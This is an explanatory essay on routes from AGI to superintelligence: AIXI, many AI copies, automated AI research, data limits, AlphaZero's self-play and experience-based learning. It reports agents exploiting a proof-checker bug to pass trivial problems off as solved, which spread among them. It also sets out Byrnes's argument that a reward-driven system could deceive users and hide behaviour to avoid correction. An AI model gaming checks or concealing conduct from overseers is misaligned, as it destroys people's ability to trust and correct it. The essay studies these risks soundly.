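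Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, and only two programs could describe how they work. In a 2-bit program the left button gives a reward, and in a 4-bit program the right one does. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/16, so the first is four times as likely and AIXI presses the left button. If it receives nothing, it eliminates that program and presses the right button from then on. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to bring at least as much reward as it gives up.

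Hutter proved that no agent can earn a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. If a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, as most researchers believe, those environments include our own world. The theory therefore gives "more intelligent than any human" a definite meaning that doesn't depend on people, on a scale whose maximum is AIXI's score. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter showed that computable agents can come as close to its score as you like. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table, which nobody knows how to fill in.

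That gap between existence and construction is the main weakness of the argument from AIXI. AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that even the score is hard to turn into a practical test. Researchers have written programs that get closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power, but in the simplest versions, steady gains in intelligence require explosive growth in computation. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

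AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, while Google's self-driving system already had plenty. Genewein and colleagues think a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tests became broader.

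Predicting data well and compressing it are equivalent tasks, so a pretrained large model can be seen as a limited version of the predictor inside AIXI. Adding planning to such a model would roughly follow AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues see this as some reason to believe that current methods could reach superintelligence, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

### Four routes upwards

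Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which developers might get from AGI to ASI. Several could happen at once:

- **Scaling:** using more computing power, larger models and more data. It is unclear how much more capable this would make the systems.
- **New methods:** replacing the current approach to building and training models. Nobody can forecast breakthroughs of this kind.
- **Collectives:** having many AGI systems work together. Researchers don't yet understand well how such groups behave.
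- **Recursive improvement:** using AI to speed up AI research. Progress might accelerate sharply or soon die out.

Even people who are confident that superintelligence is possible don't know whether big obstacles remain on these routes. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "It isn't clear." It argues that researchers will probably overcome any remaining obstacles, as they did with image recognition in 2012, Go in 2016 and fluent text in 2020. These successes are a good reason not to treat a current weakness as permanent. But they were chosen in hindsight from problems that researchers had solved, so they are little help in predicting how long the next problem will take.

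### Millions of copies

The argument from collectives doesn't require any single system to be smarter than a person. Suppose AI systems stop improving at about the human level, but computing power continues to grow. Developers could then run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Groups of people achieve things that no individual can, so a large enough group of copies might outperform every human organisation. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how such a group would not count as ASI.

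A million copies of an AGI running at ten times human speed would supply enough labour. DeepMind's threshold for ASI corresponds to roughly 300,000 person-years of expert work in one year, and the copies would do ten million, about thirty times as much. An AGI in DeepMind's sense need only match the median person, so the copies would first have to acquire expertise, but developers could train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it. Whether so much labour would produce the results of a superb organisation depends on how well the copies' work combines.

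Coordination is one difficulty. People communicate slowly, so large organisations need layers of management. An AI manager could in principle talk to every worker directly, and copies could exchange memories instead of writing reports. Each exchange would take less time and effort, but a million workers still form about 500 billion pairs, so even a digital organisation would need departments, markets or some other way to limit who deals with whom. Genewein and colleagues accept that coordination takes more effort as the group grows.

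Some tasks are also hard to divide. If a project takes ten years, and a tenth of the work consists of steps that each depend on the one before, it will still take at least a year however many workers share the rest. Copies running at ten times human speed would cut the sequential part to about five weeks. But if that year is spent waiting for an experiment, neither faster copies nor more of them will shorten it.

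Copies may also make the same mistakes. If 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they are identical copies that always agree, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Human groups benefit from their members' different knowledge and training. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is an open question how much a group of similar models can gain from working together. Developers could give the copies different training or instructions, but copies of one model might still share its blind spots.

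Bad habits can also spread among AI agents. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and others (2026) in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no power to punish the cheats, and the experimenters concluded that such powers could have contained the problem.

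The argument from collectives is strongest for work that divides into many parts whose results can be checked separately. AI systems have already found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. More copies could search more code. The argument is weaker for a problem that depends on one new idea. Genewein and colleagues say the main question may be whether groups can handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

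### Limits that remain

This view is compatible with limits on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several constraints that would apply to any superintelligence.

No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can work together. Erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Brains operate far short of both limits. Light, for example, travels more than two million times faster than the fastest nerve signals.

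The physical world sets tighter limits. Factories take time to build, and a crop trial needs a growing season. Simulations can replace some experiments but not all, because nobody can simulate an economy or a living organism precisely enough. Measurements are never perfectly accurate, so some events will remain unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is.

Mathematics and computer science also set limits. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This task, called the halting problem, is the best-known undecidable problem. Other problems are solvable in principle, but the computation they need grows so fast with their size that large cases cannot be solved in practice. All of these limits also apply to people, so they give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

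Mathematical limits on computation are also a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do in practice, because many of them concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. Playing chess perfectly would require searching more possible games than any computer could examine. Chess programs still beat every human by examining a small fraction of the possibilities and estimating the rest. Similarly, the halting problem doesn't prevent programmers from proving that particular programs will stop.

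Showing that a task is beyond superintelligence would require proving that even good approximate solutions are infeasible to compute. Computer scientists have proved this for some problems, under standard assumptions, but Genewein and colleagues say that theory offers much less guidance on approximate solutions than on exact ones. Optimists also cannot assume that good approximations are feasible. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be, and how much computation it needs, may be to look for one and run it.

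## The view that automated AI research will carry AI past human ability

People who hold this view expect AI to pass the human level mostly through its own research. An AI that matched human AI researchers would design an AI that was better at research, which would then design a better one still. Genewein and colleagues point out that each generation can also leave tools, proofs and training data for the next, so AI could improve even if the network's design stayed the same.

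### From Good's argument to company plans

Good originally argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century.

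Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because he didn't show that the improvements would stay large. If the first gain were 10 points and each later one were half the size of the one before, the gains would never total more than 20 points, however many generations followed. An explosion requires the gains to stay large, or to arrive faster as they shrink.

Recent versions of the argument start from a weaker machine. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to replace the staff who do AI research could set off a runaway loop without more chips, because better algorithms would get more out of the existing ones. Training a new system takes months and testing ideas can require a lot of computing power, but they think there may be ways around both problems.

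In a 2026 article, the research group Forethought dates the start of such an explosion to the point where a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together, the two might do ten times as much research work as the people alone, because people could leave the execution to AI and spend their time on planning.

AI companies now plan for something like this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, states a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress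 could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check those results. Pachocki also thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that full recursive self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but they argue that AI could greatly speed up research without having brilliant ideas. They say that breakthroughs come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Anthropic's models already do well. Even if people still chose the research directions, each could oversee far more work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

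Researchers disagree about how far the loop would go. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on self-improvement, so the group probably took the idea more seriously than the field as a whole.

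### The numbers behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long each step from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence would take if people did the work alone and the computing power for training did not increase. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of each step. The last column below is a simplified calculation from their middle estimates, in which the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work.

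| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Length with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× rising to 25× | 4.8 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25× rising to 250× | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250× rising to 2,000× | 1.9 months |

Each step is about five times as hard as the one before but takes less time, because the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty. If the speed-up stayed at 25×, the last step alone would take nearly four years.

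Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave a median of about a year for the whole sequence, but the range was wide. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario, they gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would follow between June 2027 and some time after 2100. They later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had also changed its model to allow for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast explosions less likely. The model still assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the timelines a bit.

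### Three ways to run short of data

That assumption matters because current models learned AI research largely from people. They were trained on millions of human explanations and billions of lines of human code, and processed 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person does in a lifetime. If progress depends on such material, it might stop when AI needs to learn things that nobody has written down.

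Forethought's article, which examines this objection in detail, distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. For a model learning to program, more quantity would mean more exercises of the same difficulty. Higher quality would mean harder exercises or better solutions. Wider coverage would mean material on skills the existing data doesn't cover, such as deciding which program is worth writing.

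Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, meaning the same ability from less computing power and less data. Developers can also test a thousand training methods on the same collection of text. However, some methods show their full value only in larger training runs. Forethought accepts that this could prevent an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power.

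Gaps in training data could be a problem before the loop starts. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of AI research. Forethought thinks this might significantly delay automating it. Its more optimistic conclusion applies only once AI can do the research.

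### The human-quality ceiling

Data quality becomes a problem later. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the quality of the best data that developers could easily get from human experts and their work. A good undergraduate's solutions are below this ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it. The boundary is vague because developers can slightly improve an expert's solution or make an existing exercise somewhat harder.

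So far, developers have improved their training data mostly by bringing it closer to this ceiling. They remove bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and turn existing software into exercises. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. In each case, developers only have to extract skill that already exists in a person or a finished product.

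Training a model on experts' work stops helping once the model is better than the experts. If a model designs experiments better than any human researcher, a recording of the best researcher at work would show it a worse way to do the job. Rebuilding a famous program would teach little to a model that can already write a better one.

Forecasts may therefore be too optimistic even if they describe the past correctly. Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old one. Some of that saving may have come from better data, which will be harder to obtain beyond human ability.

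AI would then have to make the better data itself. One method is to let a model think for much longer than usual, perhaps spending ten hours designing an experiment, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. Developers could then train its successor to produce a design of that quality in ten minutes, and let the successor spend ten hours on something harder. This approach, called iterated distillation and amplification, resembles how AlphaZero learned board games. AlphaZero searched ahead to improve on its first choice of move, then learned to choose the better move immediately.

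AI could also set itself harder problems, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it could try to write a training program that matches the current one's accuracy with half the computing power. It wouldn't need to know in advance how to write the program, because running it would show whether it worked. Human experts already set tasks that they can check but could not solve themselves, and a successful attempt at one of these exceeds the quality of human work.

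The checking is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models repeatedly trained on their own unimproved output stop getting better and can get worse. Long thinking and trial runs also use computing power that could have gone to other experiments, so Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in progress when AI passes the ceiling. The slowdown may be small, because data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and software progress may not have slowed there.

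### The paradigm tax

Another problem is that training data would contain little about new techniques. Models learn about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and working programs in which people used the design, broke it and repaired it. If a model invented a replacement and wrote a single report about it, a successor trained on that report might be able to recite the new equations, but when a training run failed, it would have no record of similar failures to learn from. The successor might therefore be worse at working with the new design than with the Transformer, even if the new design were better.

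AI might match human researchers on the techniques they taught it, then fall behind them on the techniques it invented, because current training methods have low sample efficiency. AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

AI could write the missing tutorials and programs. One more report would do little, so the AI would have to produce a large and varied collection showing the technique in use. That would take extra computing power, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. A company that stayed with familiar techniques wouldn't need such a collection, but it would miss some of the better techniques.

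People also have to learn new techniques, and they start with no experience of them. Thousands of copies of an AI could practise a new technique at once and pool what they learned. Forethought expects the tax to disappear when AI learns about as efficiently as people do, though probably not until late in the intelligence explosion.

A reader's comment under Forethought's article raises a good objection. Judgement about which experiments to run goes out of date as a field changes, and keeping it current means learning from a few recent results, so progress might not be able to accelerate much until AI can learn from about as few examples as people can. The article allows that AI could match human researchers before then if it compensated by testing constantly and thinking for a very long time. In practice, it expects people to keep doing the parts of the work that have little data. That would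 help at the beginning of an explosion, but less as the research moved beyond what people understood.

### Does the handicap stay constant?

Forethought's main argument is that these problems would slow every stage by about the same factor, so progress would still accelerate. In its example, two stages that would have taken 4 months and 1 month instead take 6 months and 1.5 months.

The argument depends on how the handicap from running out of useful human data changes from one improvement to the next. Suppose a longer sequence of four improvements would take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months if that data never ran out. The table compares a constant handicap, which makes every stage 50% longer, with two that also start at 50% but grow.

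| Stage | No handicap | Constant handicap | Handicap grows 10% per stage | Handicap grows 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 25.3 |
| Total | 33 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 87.2 |

A constant handicap, whether 1.5 or any other factor, multiplies the length of every stage equally, so the second stage is still three quarters as long as the first. A handicap that grows slowly weakens the acceleration without ending it. In this example, the stages stop getting shorter if the handicap grows by about 29–40% per stage, depending on the stage, so growth of 50% per stage makes each stage longer than the one before.

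If AI reached the human-quality ceiling only after the second stage, the stages would last 12, 9, 10.5 and 7.5 months. Progress would slow once and then speed up again, as Forethought predicts. The calculation assumes that the stages would get shorter without a data problem, which depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Forethought expects a constant factor because no stage above the ceiling can use a stock of better human data, so the loss affects every stage equally. Every stage does lack that data, but its length also depends on how hard it is to make the replacement data, and the argument does not show that this is equally hard at every stage.

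The handicap would probably grow at first. Early new techniques may be variations on the Transformer, so much of what people have written would still apply, and experts could still help to design exercises and judge results. Later techniques might have little in common with anything people had written about. But the handicap could not keep growing in this way once human data had become useless, and better learning methods could then shrink it. These reasons support Forethought's conclusion that the handicap would affect the early stages most.

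The effort needed for checking has no such limit. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem" in which recursive improvement may stall if developers cannot produce reliable scores for general, superhuman ability as fast as the systems improve. Pachocki says current algorithms already improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If each generation's research took much more computing power to check than the last, the handicap could keep growing long after human data stopped mattering.

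Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. The constant handicap in the table is within that limit, but the fastest-growing one makes the four stages take 2.6 times as long. For a new training method, whether the handicap grows may depend on whether a small experiment can predict how well the method will work in a full-sized model. Genewein and colleagues expect that even very fast digital researchers will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

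## The view that superintelligence must learn from its own experience

Forethought expects the human-quality ceiling to slow progress only for a while, but Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, treat it as the main obstacle to superintelligence. They argue that a system trained on what people have written inherits people's limits, and that the way past them is reinforcement learning from the consequences of its own actions. David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

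Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", so their argument is about what comes after AGI, not AGI itself. The next step would be new theorems and scientific discoveries, which they say existing human data cannot contain. They also think that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data that could improve a strong model. They say progress from imitation alone is already slowing, but give no measurements.

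A fixed method of generating artificial data would help only until the model became too capable to learn from it. Data from a system's own attempts improves as the system does. For example, a program that gets better at a game produces better games to learn from. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more with the help of software that checks proofs. Genewein and colleagues think self-generated data might overcome a shortage of human data fairly smoothly.

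Silver and Sutton illustrate the limits of human text by noting that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds. This is a good argument against learning only from opinions, but texts also record observations that nobody has explained. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory before general relativity accounted for it. Some discoveries may be possible from existing data alone, and researchers can test this by training models only on old texts.

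Silver and Sutton want systems that learn for months or years on end. A science assistant, for example, might run simulations, propose experiments and adjust its approach as results came in. It could also learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human language. Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to feedback as learning, even if the network's parameters stay the same, so a system that learned from its own notes could qualify.

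### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to found a London company that takes a more extreme position. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its goal is "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, call the planned system a "superlearner" and promise "No pre-training. No imitation." They say it would learn everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs by acting in "a world built to teach it". Silver and Sutton's paper proposes only that experience should come to outweigh human data, and its main recent example, AlphaProof, used both.

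David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). A British government fund, Sovereign AI, also invested (Sovereign AI, 2026). The company has published no paper, demonstration or benchmark result, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, so investors were paying for Silver's record. The best evidence for learning without human data still comes from board games.

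### How AlphaZero learned

In 2017 Silver's team at DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. Both programs repeat a cycle in which a neural network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the improved moves.

The network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is the set of probabilities for each possible move. The second, *v*, estimates the result, where +1 is a win for the player about to move and −1 is a loss. The network's parameters are random at the start, so its first move probabilities are useless.

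Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

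Q is the average estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability the network gave the move, and k sets how much the search explores. The second part is large for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

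The search visits promising moves more often, so the share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own. The program plays a move according to **π**, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, *z*.

Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

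l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared error in predicting the result. It is zero if the network was certain of a win and the player won.
- **−πᵀ log p** measures how far the network's proposal is from the search's choice. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds these up and reverses the sign.
- **c‖θ‖²** is a small penalty on large parameters, θ, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. AlphaGo Zero used c = 0.0001.

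Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and estimates the result at 0.2. The search visits the moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times, so **π** is 25%, 70% and 5%. The player goes on to win, so the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched **π** exactly. Training therefore raises the network's estimate for this position and the probability it gives the second move. The next search starts from the better probabilities and can use its 1,600 simulations on better lines of play.

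Nobody ever shows the program a good move. The search can find better moves than the network because it does more computation, and the results of finished games correct the network's estimates.

### The results

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips against its opponent's 48. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The larger network's Elo rating is below. A lead of 200 Elo points means a 75% chance of winning.

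| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without the search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a 100-game match. Much of its strength comes from search, since its network alone is rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower.

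The team also tested imitation directly by training a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

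*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In those four hours, the team used 5,000 chips just to generate the training games. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The team used the same method for each type of game but trained a separate copy for each, so no single trained system could play them all.

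### What the games supplied

AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so it could work out what position would follow from any sequence of moves. People cannot work out the effects of a new drug or a change in tax policy this way. Kahn notes that a later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned several games without being given the rules. A system can therefore learn to predict consequences for itself, but MuZero still had to practise in an environment that followed fixed rules.

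AlphaGo Zero also finished about 19 games a second over its three days of training, and a bad move did no harm. A laboratory that completed one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to get as many results, and a thousand such laboratories would need about 13 years. Better sample efficiency would reduce the number of experiments needed.

Every finished game had an unambiguous winner. To ensure this in Go, the team used a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position. The scoring rules that people use aren't well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, as often happens when beginners play.

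Playing against itself also helped the program because its opponent was always about as good as it was. Even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so the program could learn from its very first games. In most other problems, the difficulty doesn't change to match the learner's ability.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs of this kind never progressed from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They think training on human data succeeded because it gave systems a much wider range of abilities, but that those systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They propose building systems with both strengths.

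### The abstraction barrier

Human data might also limit which concepts a system can form. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, has suggested that systems trained on human concepts face an "abstraction barrier". They can recombine those concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a related argument by Lerchner, that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they are meant to generate. The paper distinguishes composition, which combines existing ideas, from abstraction, which turns a recurring pattern into a new idea that can be used elsewhere.

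Temperature is a possible example. A language model is trained on thousands of explanations of temperature and can apply the concept to unfamiliar problems. If Lerchner is right, a similar model whose training data lacked the concept could not have invented it from records of ice melting and metal expanding.

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test because most new concepts can be explained in old words. If a model proposed a useful quantity that nobody had defined before, researchers could disagree about whether it was a new concept or a clever combination of existing ones.

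AlphaZero shows that a machine can form concepts that people lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work by Schut and others (2023), who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero had not learned from human games, so this doesn't show whether a system trained on human concepts could do the same. AlphaZero also didn't start from raw observation, because its developers gave it a board already divided into squares, with the pieces identified.

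Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, reply that collectives of AI systems might go further than people even if the barrier exists, because they could explore many more combinations of existing concepts. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Human experts each know only a few fields well, so they can try few of these combinations. Most combinations would be useless, however, so a collective would still need a way to tell which ones worked.

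### Where rewards would come from

Silver and Sutton propose basing a system's rewards on measurements of what happens in the world. At present, they say, an expert typically judges a model's action before anyone has seen its effects. They compare this to judging a cake by its recipe. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the judges underrate. If the reward instead depends on whether people enjoy the cake, an odd-looking recipe can score well. They call such rewards "grounded" and give examples including exam results, heart rate, profit, energy use and the strength of a material.

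No single signal would make a system useful for whatever people ask. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the network at first mostly rewards the number of steps walked. The assistant schedules long evening walks, and the user sleeps badly and complains. The network then gives more weight to sleep and resting heart rate, and the assistant can learn from thousands of readings under the new reward. A small amount of human feedback would thus guide a much larger amount of learning from measurements.

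This is a reasonable plan for a fitness assistant, where readings arrive daily and the user can tell whether life is improving. It is much less convincing for some of their more ambitious examples, such as rewarding a system that works on global warming according to measured carbon dioxide. The level of carbon dioxide depends on billions of people and changes slowly, so it would be hard to tell whether the system's advice had made any difference. Silver and Sutton admit that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this could naturally slow self-improvement.

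Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that their proposal doesn't solve the problem of what such a system would end up wanting. If its reward depends on measurements and on what users say, it has reason to treat people well only when this raises the reward. It could also raise the reward by deceiving users about the results or pressuring them to say they are satisfied. Byrnes expected that developers could train out flagrant lying and cheating, because they can see and penalise it, but a more capable system could learn from the same penalties to cheat only when nobody would notice.

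As a safeguard, Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward as they went along. In their example, people would become concerned about a system told to make paperclips and change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes's objection suggests a more serious difficulty, which is that a system that can plan ahead might foresee the correction and hide whatever would cause concern. Byrnes thinks human brains also use a form of reinforcement learning, but with built-in rewards that include social ones, such as the pleasure of being liked and admired. Nobody yet understands these social rewards well enough to write them into a machine.

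Byrnes's objection is about whether people could control the result, not whether reinforcement learning can produce very capable systems. Reward hacking would become an obstacle to building superintelligence if it were so easy that systems stopped getting better at the real task.

### Is human data a handicap?

People who argue for discarding human data usually cite move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Human commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning the game. Kahn explains that human judges scoring AlphaGo's moves in training might have marked this one down. Reinforcement learning purists conclude that a superintelligence would have to learn from scratch, without human knowledge.

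That conclusion doesn't follow, because the program that played move 37 started by imitating human experts and then surpassed them through self-play. AlphaGo Master also started with human games, and no professional beat it. Starting from human examples did not limit either program to the human level. Relying on humans to judge the results might have limited them, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this wherever the results can be checked automatically.

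Human data may still have left AlphaGo Master somewhat weaker than it could have been, since AlphaGo Zero beat it so heavily. The match doesn't settle this, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features of the game, which could also have weakened it.

Outside games, learning from scratch could be extremely slow. Suppose a system writes answers by picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only one 20-token answer earns a reward. The system would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts on average to find that answer, and would learn nothing until then. A pretrained model can often produce a correct answer within a few attempts, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward. Silver and Sutton themselves note that human data reduced the need for exploration.

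A company that refuses human data therefore has to build a world whose tasks progress from easy enough for a beginner to hard enough for a superintelligence. People would have to design at least the beginning of that world, and their choices could limit what the system learned in it. The system would also need to understand requests. Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on turning a goal such as "help me learn Spanish" into a reward, which is much harder for a model that hasn't been trained on human text. A learner could pick up language by dealing with people, as children do, but then it would be learning from human data. Silver and Sutton accept that human data and experience overlap, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

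The leading models combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, and many researchers expect this approach to keep working. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that reinforcement learning centred on human data and feedback could not take systems beyond existing human knowledge. Systems that started from human text have since gone beyond that knowledge in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. These results count strongly against the claim that a system must discard human data to discover anything new. They are compatible with the milder claim that it must also learn from its own attempts. Only experiments can show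 how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model learned in pretraining.

Learning from scratch might still work better in the end. In DeepMind's Go experiment, the network that imitated experts was ahead at first, but the one that learned from scratch overtook it within a day. Nobody has shown a similar reversal in a field as broad as science, where a system cannot play millions of games against itself and find out each time who won.

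## The view that only use in the real world supplies the needed feedback

A company could try to supply all the experience its AI learns from inside a data centre, using simulated tasks and automatic scores. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would work for programming and not much else. He expects superintelligence to arrive field by field, as businesses and other organisations use AI and developers learn from the results. He rejects the expectation that a closed data centre, once it had automated AI research, would soon produce systems better than people at everything.

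### Practice and missing records

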